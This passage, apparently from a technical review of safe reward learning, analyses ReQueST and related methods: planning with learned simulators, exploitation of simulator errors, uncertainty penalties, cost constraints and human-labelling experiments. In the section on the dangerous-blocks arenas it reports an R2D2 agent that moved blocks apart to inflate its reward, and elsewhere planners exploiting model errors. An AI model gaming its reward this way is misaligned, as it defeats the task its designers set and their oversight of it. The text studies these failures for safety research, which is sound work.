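2. The planner draws 128 random sequences of 100 actions. Each starts with a random number of turns, all to the left or all to the right, and then goes straight ahead.
3. The simulator predicts the 100 frames that would follow from each sequence.
4. The reward model scores every frame, the program adds any bonus for eating an apple, and the planner computes each sequence's return, r₁ + 0.99r₂ + 0.99²r₃ + … + 0.99⁹⁹r₁₀₀.
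5. The agent carries out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest return.

An episode has up to 900 steps and lasts about 15 seconds, so each plan looks about 1.7 seconds ahead. A full episode takes 18 plans and 230,400 simulated frames. Even with the work spread over 50 machines, planning an episode took about 15 minutes, or 60 times as long as the episode.

In principle, any reinforcement learning algorithm could use the learned reward to train a policy. Reddy and colleagues chose planning because their method already produces a simulator, and Rahtz and colleagues chose it because it is simple and needs no further training. Planning also responds to new labels as soon as the reward model has learned from them, whereas a policy would need retraining. However, planning makes decisions slowly, which would rule out this version for a real car.

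Reddy and colleagues search for the best actions by gradient ascent, as they do when generating queries. Rahtz and colleagues sampled action sequences at random because their bonus jumps from 0 to 100 and has no useful gradient. None of their candidate sequences lets the agent turn, walk and turn again, so it can get around a red block only by combining several plans. The agent also carries out each set of 50 actions without checking them against new frames. Planning again after every action would correct mistakes sooner but would take 50 times as much computation.

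### How errors build up and how planning exploits them

Each plan starts from real frames, so errors from one plan do not carry over into the next. Within a plan, however, the simulator bases each prediction on the previous one. Suppose, for illustration, that a cliff edge has a 1% chance of permanently disappearing from the simulated scene at each step. The probability that the edge is still there is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, after 50 steps and about 0.37 after 100 steps. A route that goes over the edge at step 100 would therefore look safe about 63% of the time.

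Choosing the best of many sequences makes this worse. Suppose ten of the 128 sequences go over the edge at step 50 and their errors are independent. Each has a 39% chance of looking safe, so the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If there is an apple near the edge, a sequence that wrongly looks safe may also have the highest predicted return, in which case the agent will walk off.

This can happen even if the errors don't favour danger. Suppose all 128 sequences would really earn 10, and the predictions are normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The average error is zero, but the highest of the 128 predictions will be too high by about 2.6 on average. With 10,000 sequences it would be too high by about 3.9, so a more thorough search can make the agent rely more on errors.

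Researchers call this model exploitation. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes it as a tendency to favour unfamiliar inputs whose predictions are wrongly optimistic, and likens these to adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a classifier. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person. Citing *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), they call exploitation essentially unavoidable when a model is imperfect.

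In the arena, the reward model scores images the simulator generates, so an error in one model can cause an error in the other. Because contractors scored unrecognisable frames 0 and danger −1, a plan in which the scene becomes unrecognisable could score better than one that clearly shows the edge. An apple that disappears from the simulated scene at close range could also trigger the bonus for eating it.

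### What went wrong in the arena

To find out why their agent failed, Rahtz and colleagues could load a situation from the real arena into the simulator, steer from there by keyboard, and watch the predicted reward. If the agent had stopped short of an apple, this could show whether the reward failed to rise on the way to the apple or the simulated scene became incoherent.

They could also look at the sequences the planner had rejected. In one episode, an apple was in view but the agent turned and walked away. The planner had simulated walking to the apple, but the reward model did not respond to it. Being able to check this is an advantage of planning, since a trained policy gives an action without listing the alternatives.

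The reward model rarely missed a clearly visible apple. More often, its predictions fluctuated as simulated apples flickered, failed to rise steadily as the agent approached, or fell just short of the value that triggers the bonus. The researchers suspect that poor simulated images caused most of these mistakes, but say the difficulty of sketching exact values may also have contributed.

These reward-model mistakes all concern apples. Rahtz and colleagues do not trace any particular fall or contact with a block to an error in the simulator or the reward model, so it is unclear how many accidents came from exploitation of such errors.

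The simulator was not good enough for testing the finished agent before deployment. Even a better one would provide only weak evidence of safety if the agent also planned with it. If the cliff edge disappears from the simulator's predictions during planning, it may also disappear during the safety test. A second simulator, trained on different recordings, would be a more independent check.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

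One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the predicted return wherever the simulator is uncertain. Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Rahtz and colleagues included one in their planners. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) makes it central to its method, Sim-OPRL. The method is meant for settings such as intensive care, where an algorithm can't try out treatments on patients but can use records of past treatment and ask clinicians which of two courses of treatment is better.

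Sim-OPRL trains five simulators on different random samples of the recordings and five reward models on the answers so far. It then chooses each question as follows:

- For each reward model, it trains the policy that earns the most reward in simulation, minus a penalty wherever the simulators disagree.
- It simulates ten runs of each policy.
- It asks the person to compare the two runs for which the reward models disagree most about the answer.

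After the last answer, it trains the final policy to maximise

R̂(s, a) − λ_R u_R(s, a) − λ_T u_T(s, a),

where R̂ is the predicted reward, u_R and u_T measure the disagreement among the reward models and among the simulators, and the two λs set the size of the penalties. Pace and colleagues call this pessimism about the dynamics and optimism about the rewards. The method asks about behaviour whose reward is uncertain but avoids behaviour whose consequences are uncertain.

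In the made-up example, if five simulators lost the edge independently, all five would lose it by step 50 only about 1% of the time. Otherwise, at least one would still show the edge, and the disagreement would count against the plan. Real simulators trained on similar recordings are likely to make similar mistakes, so the protection is weaker than this. If no recording shows an edge, all five may predict that there isn't one.

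### What the Sim-OPRL guarantee covers

Pace and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse the final policy can be than the best possible one. With a chosen high probability,

shortfall ≤ H × R_max × C × √(a/N) + 2κ × √(b/M).

H is the number of steps in a run, R_max is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of recorded transitions, and M is the number of human answers. C measures how poorly the recordings cover the behaviour of the best policy. The terms a and b depend mainly on the range of simulators and reward models the networks can represent, and κ depends mainly on how strongly people's answers respond to differences in reward.

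The first term does not depend on M, the number of human answers, so more answers can't make up for a poor simulator. If the target shortfall is ε and the first term is ε_T, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)². For a target of 20, a simulator with ε_T = 15 requires four times as many answers as one with ε_T = 10. If ε_T is 20 or more, the theorem can't guarantee the target however many answers people give.

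When people compare recorded trajectories instead, the second term has an extra factor, which can be very large if the recordings contain little of the best policy's behaviour. Simulated trajectories remove this factor, which is a formal argument for asking people about hypothetical behaviour.

The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true dynamics and the true reward, training finds the best fit, the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour, and people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that total reward lies between 0 and R_max, so a catastrophe can reduce it by at most R_max. The result limits the loss of average reward but doesn't limit the number of accidents.

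The limit is also very loose. For the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about e^R_max, so if total reward can range from 0 to 10, κ is about 22,000. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what the shortfall depends on than for predicting its size.

Pace and colleagues also tested the method with a program that answered from the true reward. They counted how many answers it needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The table shows the averages.

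| Task | Recorded trajectories | Simulated trajectories | Real trajectories, with further interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state example | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The table's results for recorded trajectories come from choosing the pairs whose answers were most uncertain. The last column comes from a different algorithm, which can act in the real environment and improve its simulator as it learns.

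In the five-state example, every recorded trajectory passes through the one state with a negative reward, so comparing recordings reveals little about how bad that state is. The simulator can combine parts of different recordings into a trajectory that avoids the state, and the person can then compare it with a recorded one.

In the same example, performance dropped when the researchers removed the penalty for uncertain dynamics from either the final policy or the choice of questions. The recordings do not show how to reach one of the states, and without the penalty the method relies on its guesses about that state.

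The penalty makes an agent avoid unfamiliar situations instead of learning about them, whereas ReQueST's novelty queries target them. If an agent is deployed somewhere its recordings barely cover, every available plan may have a large penalty, which would then give little help in choosing between them.

### Keeping danger separate from reward

Even if the simulator and reward model are perfectly accurate, a planner that adds rewards and penalties into one total can trade safety for reward. In the arena, it can choose a route that spends ten steps too close to a block because the bonus for an apple outweighs the penalty.

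*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) avoids this trade by training a separate cost model. At each step, the planner simulates many action sequences and estimates the cost of each over a whole episode. If enough sequences are below a cost limit, it ranks only those, by reward. If too few are, it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first. It then samples new sequences similar to the top-ranked ones, repeats the process several times and carries out one action. In the example above, a limit of five steps near a block would rule out the dangerous route, however large the bonus.

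In another version, the planner ranks the safe sequences by reward minus λ × cost. λ adjusts to the cost the agent incurs in the real environment, so the agent becomes more cautious if it has been exceeding the limit. Because planning at every step is slow, Huang and colleagues also offer a version that trains a policy on simulated runs of 15 steps.

They report nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium, a public set of simulated robot tasks. But the agent gets the cost signal from the environment during training, so it learns which actions are dangerous by taking them. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies a similar design to self-driving cars but works from a fixed dataset, training a policy on simulated driving that includes safety estimates.

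ReQueST could use the same kind of planner without learning from accidents. Its users already label transitions as unsafe, so the predicted probability of that label could serve as the cost without being converted into a reward. The planner would then no longer trade danger for apples, but it could still exploit errors in the simulator, because a cliff edge that has disappeared from the simulation has no predicted cost.

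### Correcting the models

Another option is to show people what the planner would choose and let them correct the reward model. ReQueST does this before deployment by searching for behaviour with the highest predicted reward. MoP-RL, the method in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* that takes its questions from the planner, does it throughout training. As the planner improves its candidates, the reward model rates them more highly, so people can quickly spot behaviour that scores well but is unwanted.

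MoP-RL takes less of people's time than ReQueST, since they give one answer per pair of trajectories instead of labeling every step. Its safety advantage is less clear, because its agent acts in the real environment while the reward model is still learning, and the recordings used to train the simulator come from random actions or from a policy rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states.

The method also saves less real interaction than the headline results suggest. In a simple maze, MoP-RL reached the goal in every test after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE, which has no simulator, needed 200. But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to train its simulator, and PEBBLE had used 150 for its initial exploration, so PEBBLE needed far fewer in total. The simulator was clearly worthwhile when the agent saw the maze only as an image. With ten demonstrations and 2,800 runs in total, MoP-RL succeeded in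 69% of tests, while PEBBLE never succeeded, even after 8,300 runs. A program that made no mistakes answered the questions in these comparisons.

Correcting the reward model doesn't correct the simulator, and it can lead the reward model to reward the simulator's errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of two simulated routes through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three by passing through a wall. A person asked which route is better for the task may choose the shorter one, which teaches the reward model to favour a route that is impossible in the real maze.

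Simulators can be corrected with recordings of real failures. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner inside a fixed simulator of a robot arm that handles a cube. When the gripper missed the cube, the simulator sometimes predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm, and the planner exploited this error. The researchers then ran the planner on the actual task, retrained the simulator on recordings of those runs, and retrained the planner. Performance on the harder goals rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one simulator and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The paper leaves open when the planner will start exploiting simulator errors again. Missing a cube does no harm, but where failures are dangerous, this remedy requires the accidents that ReQueST is meant to prevent.

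RENEW instead asks people to correct the simulator. A person sees two simulated clips and says which is more physically realistic, whatever happens in the task. The probability that they choose the first is modelled as

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the clips under the simulator, without the term for the starting state. This is the comparison formula used for reward models, with realism in place of reward. Training on the answers makes the simulator assign a higher likelihood to the movements people find plausible. The method starts most clips from states where an ensemble of simulators disagrees, since exploitation is most likely there.

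Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on simulators each trained on 500 recorded transitions. In a 10 × 10 maze, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. The share reached 93.2% when the clips started from states chosen uniformly at random. RENEW also improved the simulator in a box-pushing puzzle, where training with randomly chosen starting states made it worse.

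The tasks were small puzzles and mazes, and a program that knew the true dynamics answered the questions. The method is also a poor substitute for recorded transitions when people can collect them safely. Simulators trained from scratch with randomly chosen questions needed about a million answers to match the results from 1,000 recorded transitions.

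## Experiments with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested the complete method, from generating queries to deploying an agent, on handwritten digits, the square map and Car Racing. According to the public code page, *ReQueST*, a "synthetic oracle", or simulated user, supplied every label. The researchers describe these as tests under ideal assumptions, one of which is that the user never tires or makes mistakes.

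Each task has a training environment for gathering information and a test environment for measuring the resulting agent's performance. In ReQueST, the simulated user gives feedback on behaviour that its simulator generates, whereas in the baselines the feedback covers only behaviour that an agent has carried out in the training environment. The baselines are adapted from earlier methods such as that of Christiano and colleagues. In one, the agent acts at random, and in the other it pursues the reward predicted so far. Each experiment had three runs with different random seeds.

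### Handwritten digits

This task involves no movement and isolates the choice of queries from the problems of planning. The state is an image, the action is a guess at which digit it shows, and performance is the share of correct guesses in the test environment. The training environment contains only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4.

The baseline can request labels only for images from the training environment, so its classifier is trained only on the labels 5 to 9. More queries of this kind won't teach it to recognize 0 to 4. ReQueST did better because its image generator could produce the missing digits.

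The generator could do this only because it had learned from all ten digits, including those in the final test. For a robot, the equivalent would be a simulator that can already depict every kind of accident and lacks only labels marking them as bad. The digit test therefore supports only the claim that, if a simulator can depict unfamiliar states, the search can find them and the labels remain useful when the agent meets those states.

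### The square map

In this task, the agent starts near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states and that the deployed agent never entered one, while the baselines had a failure rate of 75%. The charts in the post by Leike and Reddy give approximate values for this test and for Car Racing.

| Measure in the test environment | ReQueST | Baselines |
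|---|---|---|
| Map: share of runs that reach the goal | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 |
| Map: share of runs that enter the trap | falls from 0.9 to about 0 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Car Racing: true reward | peaks near 1,700 | under 1,000 |

The baseline agents never reached the goal, so the 75% is presumably the share of runs in which they entered the trap. ReQueST's agent avoided the trap but missed the goal in 20% to 40% of runs, probably because it ran out of time. Both measures are necessary because an agent that never left its starting corner would also avoid the trap.

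The baselines did badly for two reasons. Their agents found the goal early and then had no reason to explore further, so their reward models did not include the trap. Those models also extrapolated the goal region wrongly, the same error that ReQueST's early queries exposed, and predicted high reward in the upper right of the map, where the test placed the agent.

This comparison shows little about harm during training. The baseline agents started far from the trap and rarely went near it, so their training was almost as safe as ReQueST's. The difference appears only when the starting point moves. The map tests whether an agent is prepared for a new situation, which also matters for safety.

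The test was also easy for ReQueST. The researchers wrote the dynamics by hand, made each query a single jump to any point, and set λ, the weight on realism, to 0. ReQueST therefore didn't need a learned simulator that could represent the trap or a trajectory that led to it. The program simply chose points on a map, and the user said what was at each one. If the trap covered 5% of the map, for example, 60 points chosen at random would include at least one inside it 95% of the time. The baselines could not match this because they had to visit a point before asking about it. The comparison is legitimate because ReQueST is meant to remove that restriction, but the design made the outcome nearly certain.

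### False positives and reward hacking

Reddy and colleagues also claim that the method corrects reward hacking before deployment. They measure this with the reward model's false positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that it classifies as good. False positives can lead to reward hacking because an agent that pursues predicted reward will go to those states and stay there. The rate fell as ReQueST collected labels.

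A low false-positive rate is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it is an average over many states, and a planner seeks out the states the model rates highly, including those it rates wrongly. Suppose the map has 10,000 small cells and the model wrongly rates 0.1% of them as good. If one of these ten false goals is closer to the agent than the real goal, the agent may well go there, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The success rate on the map is better evidence, since an agent that reaches the goal has not been diverted to a false one.

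The measure also covers only mistakes in the reward model. It would not detect an agent that exploits errors in the simulator, and the experiment on the map used no learned simulator.

### Car Racing

Car Racing is the hardest of the three tests and the only one in which the simulator had to learn how the agent moves. Performance is measured by the true reward, which gives 10 points for each new patch of road and subtracts 1 for each step off the road.

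Reddy and colleagues claim at least twice the baselines' final performance. In Car Racing, a peak reward of 1,700 is at least twice the baselines' reward only if they scored 850 or less. That is possible, since the chart shows them somewhere under 1,000. On the map, the ratio is meaningless because the baselines never succeeded.

Kazantzidis and colleagues trained a strong model-free algorithm with access to the true reward, using the same scoring rules, and it reached about 2,800. ReQueST's peak is about 60% of that, although the two teams' versions of the game may differ in other ways. The model-free algorithm spent thousands of steps in unsafe states before it reached this level.

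We can't tell from the total reward how safely the car drove. A score of 1,700 could come from 170 new patches and no time on the grass, or from 200 new patches and 300 steps on the grass. Leike and Reddy say that ReQueST's agent avoided the grass significantly better than the baselines, but the score doesn't measure how much better.

Each method also had only three runs. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other by chance once in 20 times. This hardly matters on the map, where the baselines had almost no way to succeed. In Car Racing, the gap depends on how well each method happened to learn, so more runs would have made the result more reliable.

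### When training and test conditions match

ReQueST beat the baselines in Car Racing, even though conditions there are the same in training and in the final test. In general, however, Reddy and colleagues found that without a shift between training and test, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Asking about distant states uses labels that bring no benefit if the agent never visits those states. In their abstract, they accordingly limit the main claim to reward models that transfer to environments with different starting states.

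Car Racing may be an exception because the baselines' questions were poor even for familiar conditions. An agent that drives at random or follows an undertrained reward model will repeat similar behaviour, so its clips may contain few examples of one of the three labels. ReQueST searches for both good driving and departures from the road. If the baselines' clips did lack such variety, ReQueST's advantage in this game comes from a more balanced set of examples, and a baseline that also looked for variety might have narrowed the gap.

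Matching the baselines' performance in a dangerous environment would still be a good result for ReQueST, provided that recording data for its simulator did less harm than training the baselines. Comparing the finished agents' scores doesn't account for harm done during data collection or training.

### No test combined all the difficulties

Each test leaves out at least one thing that the method would face in real use.

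| Test | Source of the hypothetical behaviour | Length of a query | New conditions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Generator trained on all ten digits | One image | Yes |
| Map | Dynamics written by hand | One jump | Yes |
| Car Racing | Simulator learned from random driving | 50 steps | No |

ReQueST is motivated by the case of an agent that will meet dangers its training environment didn't show, with only a simulator learned from recordings to prepare it. None of the three tests has this combination. The simulator was learned only in tests where conditions stayed the same, and when conditions changed, it already modeled the new ones fully. Good results on each part separately don't guarantee good results when they are combined, because a learned simulator is likely to be least accurate in the unfamiliar states where ReQueST's questions are most valuable.

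Leike and Reddy call the map a toy task and acknowledge that they have shown the method working only in simulated domains with relatively simple dynamics. They name 3D environments with more realistic physics and other agents as the next step.

In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, another group (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) tried a version of ReQueST on a different problem. An agent watches one demonstration of someone arranging objects and must then reach the same goal in new surroundings. If the demonstration ends with a triangle between a circle and a square, the person may have wanted it between them, close to both, or close only to the square. The agent can ask which arrangements are acceptable.

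Their method, GEM, gives each arrangement a reward made up of separate rewards for pairs of objects:

R = (1/|E|) × Σ r(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the states of two objects, E is the set of pairs that matter for the goal, and |E| is their number. Each question tests a guess about which pairs matter and how. To test whether the square is irrelevant and only the distance between triangle and circle counts, the program moves the square away, rotates the triangle around the circle and asks whether the result is still acceptable. If it is, the program can label many other rotated arrangements by itself without asking again.

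Netanyahu and colleagues compared GEM with several existing methods, including ReQueST, which they rebuilt to ask an oracle about single states. The comparison therefore doesn't test ReQueST's search for whole trajectories. GEM generalised better than the baselines and needed fewer questions. Netanyahu and colleagues argue that when there are many possible states, a method that learns only from the states it has shown needs very many questions. This problem doesn't appear on the square map, where each state is only two numbers and a modest number of labelled points covers the space. GEM also has an advantage that a driving agent would lack, because GEM's designers know in advance that the goal concerns relations between pairs of objects.

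### What a simulated user leaves out

A program that has the true reward function can label real behaviour perfectly, but labelling simulated behaviour is harder. Kazantzidis and colleagues used real people in their Car Racing experiments because, they say, the true reward function does not match the clips that a learned simulator produces. The game computes its reward from the car's exact position and a list of the patches it has already visited. The learned simulator has only a code and a hidden state, which the decoder turns into pictures, so it lacks the inputs that the reward function needs.

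There are ways around this, but each makes the program an unrealistic substitute for a person. It could replay the same actions in the real game from the same starting point and use the rewards from there. Its labels would then describe what happened in the game, whereas a person would label the simulated picture. If the simulated car stayed on the road while the real one slid onto the grass, the program would label a picture of safe driving "unsafe". Alternatively, a classifier trained on real frames could label the simulated ones, but it would answer even when the image was unrecognisable, as the simulated user did in the digit test.

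Real users can also skip clips they can't judge. This keeps guesses out of the reward model's training data, but skipped queries take time and produce no labels. Experiments with a simulated user that answers every query will therefore tend to underestimate how many queries a real user needs.

A program also doesn't mind waiting. On the computers that Kazantzidis and colleagues used, generating one 50-step query took 3 minutes and 14 seconds, and the user had to stay available because later queries depend on earlier answers. They give both 2,205 and 3,675 as the number of labels behind ReQueST's best model. At 49 labels per clip, those are 45 or 75 clips. The time adds up as follows:

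- With 2,205 labels, about 61 minutes of labelling and 145 minutes of waiting.
- With 3,675 labels, about 102 minutes of labelling and 242 minutes of waiting.

The total is between three and a half and six hours for one simple game. Faster computers would shorten the waiting, but longer clips and larger simulators would lengthen it. A person may also become less attentive over hours of labelling road, grass and kerbs, while a program's labels don't get worse over time.

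The effect of labeling mistakes depends on the reward constants. With the Car Racing constants, if people label more than about 9% of off-road steps as good by mistake and the rest as unsafe, a classifier fitted to these labels will rate driving on grass above staying on road the car has already covered. With the map constants, the labels would have to be wrong 91% of the time to have this effect. A simulated user makes no mistakes, so experiments with one can't show which constants leave a safe margin for human error.

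Kazantzidis and colleagues measured the effect of mistakes for reward models trained on comparisons between clips. They changed answers at random after a person had given them:

- **Both clips safe.** With 60% of these answers wrong, the model trained with safety reasons lost some performance, but its car still almost never left the road. Models trained on ordinary preferences suffered more.
- **At least one clip unsafe.** As the share of wrong answers grew, every method eventually failed. The one with safety reasons resisted somewhat up to about 10%.

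These experiments suggest that errors about safety are much more damaging than errors about speed. They concern comparisons, however, and the results may differ for the labels that ReQueST uses.

Careful people can also disagree. A second person with the same experience answered all the questions that the method with safety reasons had used. The two people disagreed on 2% of the questions in which at least one clip was unsafe and on 23% of the others. An agent trained on the second person's answers never left the road, and its average return of 2,086 was not significantly different from the original agent's.

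These figures are encouraging, but they exclude every question that either person skipped. Most of the disagreements were about faulty or ambiguous clips, such as ones of driving along the border between road and grass. Real errors therefore probably cluster on unclear clips, whereas the added errors were random. If people consistently misjudge the same kind of scene, ReQueST's disagreement score will not reveal the mistake.

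## Experiments with human data

Two teams have tested the approach with people instead of a simulated user. Rahtz and colleagues paid contractors to explore their 3D arena and to sketch rewards for clips from the learned simulator. Kazantzidis and colleagues at the University of Southampton had a person drive in a learned simulator of Car Racing and then judge clips of the driving. Both teams ran the trained agents in the original game, where a program could keep score and count accidents.

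### Three agents in six arenas

Rahtz and colleagues ran three agents, including ReQueST and R2D2, in each of their six arenas. R2D2 is a model-free algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience, which 32 copies of the agent filled at the same time. It had the advantage of receiving the true reward. A program gave it 1 point for each apple and, in the cliff-edge arenas, took away 1 point for each fall.

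The third agent moved at random. The researchers wrote a generator that turned it for up to 5 steps, walked it forward for up to 20 and then turned it again. They chose the limits that led to the most apples. In the cliff-edge arenas, this agent still ate only about one of the three apples.

The results are medians over 15 runs with different random seeds for ReQueST and 10 for the others. The team trained only one simulator for each arena, and all the ReQueST runs in that arena used it. The spread between runs therefore doesn't show how much the results would change with a different set of recordings.

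### Fewer falls and fewer apples

In the cliff-edge arenas, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than R2D2. Rahtz and colleagues summarise this as an order-of-magnitude reduction. R2D2 fell more than 900 times even in its best case, so a 20-fold reduction would still leave about 45 falls.

The remaining falls during training were the contractors' own, so Rahtz and colleagues argue that the method could nearly eliminate unsafe events if people can avoid the danger while recording. Their test without any recordings of accidents doesn't show this, because the contractors still had those accidents before the recordings were removed.

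The count also leaves out falls in the trials that the researchers ran to choose the reward model's training settings. R2D2's figure describes a training run, so it presumably leaves out tuning runs too. The comparison may therefore be fair, but outside a computer game each tuning run could cause real accidents.

The size of the reduction depends on how well R2D2 could have done. The researchers tuned it to eat all three apples after as few steps as possible, and they kept the penalty for a fall at 1 point, equal to the reward for an apple. A larger penalty might have taught it to avoid the edge sooner, but it might also have made it too cautious to reach the apples. The 900 falls are therefore a result for one well-tuned algorithm with one penalty, and other conventional methods could lead to more or fewer.

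R2D2 did better at the task itself, eating all three apples while ReQueST ate two on average. ReQueST probably missed the apple behind the gate, which the agent can reach only by first stepping on a button. The contractors' sketching instructions assigned reward for closeness to visible apples but none for the button.

### A reward that the agent could change

In the dangerous-blocks arenas, R2D2 could barely do the task. The agent receives whatever reward the distance between the two red blocks indicates. The blocks stand about a metre apart when the reward is 0, and to give a reward of r, the program moves one of them r metres further away.

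If the agent pushes the block that the program moves, the program puts it back on the next step, but if the agent pushes the other block, the distance stays wrong until the end of the episode. If it pushes that block three metres further away, it receives 3 points on every step from then on. An episode can have 900 steps, while eating all three apples earns 3 points in total.

R2D2 learned to move the blocks as far apart as possible. This also stopped it from learning the task, because eating an apple no longer changed the reward once it was stuck at its highest value.

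ReQueST was the only agent that could do the task in these arenas. Its reward came from a network trained on people's sketches, so it earned nothing for moving the blocks apart, and people had given the lowest score to any clip in which the agent came close to a block. It touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version. The blocks appear on a semicircle around the button, and the semicircle is smaller in smaller arenas, so in the smallest one the blocks are close to the button, which the agent has to visit.

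R2D2 had no penalty for touching the blocks, so the number of times it touched them is weak evidence of how well it could learn to avoid them. If a separate program had subtracted points for each touch, R2D2 might have avoided the blocks. But the designer would have had to foresee the problem and write that program, while ReQueST needs only someone who can see that the agent is too close to a block.

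### The hours that people spent

Rahtz and colleagues report 8 person-hours for the 500 sketches in the first round, but at their own figure of 90 seconds per sketch, these would take 12.5 hours. At the same rate, both rounds together would take 17.5 hours instead of the 10 they report. The 160 hours of recording would still be about nine times as long.

Fewer sketches would have been enough for the task. The team trained reward models on different fractions of the sketches and ran each agent for 100 episodes, with ten seeds. The number of apples eaten stopped increasing after about 250 sketches, which would take a little over six hours at 90 seconds each. However, they measured only apples eaten, so safety could require a different number of sketches.

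One contractor drew all the sketches for each round. This kept the scale reasonably consistent within a round, but the experiment therefore doesn't show how results vary between people. In one round, contractors reported mild motion sickness because the interface was slow to respond. Rahtz and colleagues recommend using many people for short sessions rather than a few people for long ones.

The experiment also had no simpler baseline that learned from the same human data, such as imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy what people did. Imitation learning needs less data because it doesn't have to model the whole arena. Rahtz and colleagues argue that it can't do much better than the people it copies. Here it would also have copied the wrong behavior, because the contractors were exploring and often ignored the apples.

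They also considered training an agent directly on the recordings, with rewards from a model that had learned from sketches of those recordings, which would need no simulator. They expected this to use human judgements less efficiently, since people could judge only what the recordings showed, and noted that nobody could test such an agent without running it in the real environment. They said that a comparison with a learned safety constraint would be invaluable. They ran none of these alternatives, so their results show that ReQueST is safer than an agent that learns by trial, but not that the simulator is the best use of 160 hours of recordings.

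### Driving inside the simulator

Kazantzidis and colleagues designed DROPJ so that people would not have to wait for ReQueST's searches. In DROPJ, a person makes the clips by driving inside the simulator.

The person watches the simulated images and steers with the arrow keys, as in the real game, while the program stores each state and action. In Car Racing, a person drove 10 episodes of about 30 seconds each. They drove well in some places and deliberately went onto the grass in others.

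The program then cuts these drives into short clips at random. In the extended version of July 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues report that they also tried other ways of choosing clips and found no significant advantage. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, found that queries chosen by search clearly beat random ones in Car Racing. Random clips probably work as well here because a person's few minutes of deliberate driving already include both skilful driving and clear departures from the road.

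If each drive lasts the game's full 1,000 steps, the drives contain only 10,000 steps in all. The method uses 500 comparisons, each between two 20-step clips, for a total of 20,000 steps, so each step appears in about two comparisons on average.

To find out which part of the method makes a difference, the researchers compared four ways of training the reward model:

- ReQueST, which they rebuilt with a real person giving the good, unsafe and neutral labels.
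- DROS, which uses the same labels but takes its clips from the person's driving.
- DROP, which uses the person's driving but asks for comparisons. A variant called DROPe lets the person call two clips equal.
- DROPJ, which also asks whether each clip is safe and gives safety the strongest label.

Their upper bound on performance was DrQ-v2, the model-free algorithm that trained with the true reward.

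The table shows what the best model for each method required and how well it performed. A return of 2,400 corresponds to about 240 new patches of road if the car never leaves the road.

| Method | Seconds per answer | Answers | Answering time | Average return | Steps off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 1.66 | 3,675 | 102 min | chart only | chart only |
| DROS | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 min | chart only | chart only |
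| DROP | 7.09 | 500 | 59 min | chart only | chart only |
| DROPe | 7.36 | 500 | 62 min | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| DROPJ | 7.88 | 500 | 66 min | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| DrQ-v2 | none | none | none | about 2,800 | chart only |

The study's table lists 3,675 answers for ReQueST, but its text gives 2,205. The two figures may describe different models, because the text refers to the model with the highest return, while the table also takes time on the grass into account. But the table also lists 2,205 for DROS, so one of the numbers may be an error.

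### A person's clips against searched clips

ReQueST and DROS use the same simulator and the same types of label and reward model, so the difference between them comes mainly from the clips. DROS earned a higher return than ReQueST at every number of labels the researchers tried. All the other methods differed significantly from ReQueST in return.

The researchers attribute this to the variety of the clips. They gave each clip a diversity score, which is higher the more its states differ from each other. The average score was 25.64 for the person's clips and 14.38 for ReQueST's. They also drew a map that places similar states close together. The states from the person's driving covered the whole map, while ReQueST's formed tight clusters.

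Variety within a clip is an imperfect measure of its usefulness. For example, ReQueST's novelty search produced a clip of a standing car, which has almost no variety but can fill a gap in the reward model's training data. The direct comparison of returns is better evidence than the diversity score, and it supports the same conclusion.

The time saved is larger than the difference in quality. The person spent at least 145 minutes waiting for ReQueST's searches, while the driving took five. Some of this waiting is due to how the experiment was organised. Rahtz and colleagues collected judgements in two large rounds, and a computer could have prepared all the clips for the second round overnight. With fewer rounds, a person would wait less, but the computer would need just as long, and the clips would be based on older versions of the reward model.

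Driving by hand also gives up one of ReQueST's main safeguards, the search for reward hacking before deployment. In DROPJ, the person makes all the clips before the reward model exists, so none of the clips can target the model's mistakes. The driver also has to think of the dangers. Someone who never tries reversing onto the track from the grass will produce no clips of it, while a search might find it by accident. The two methods could be combined, with a person driving in the first round and a short search for highly rated behaviour at the end, but neither team tried this.

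### Comparisons instead of labels

After 20 minutes of the person's time, all the methods that used comparisons had a considerably higher return than DROS. A comparison takes more than four times as long as a label, but it covers 40 steps of driving instead of one, so the person spends about 0.18 seconds per step on comparisons and 1.66 on labels. Comparisons can also show that one stretch of good driving is faster than another, which the three labels can't show within a single step.

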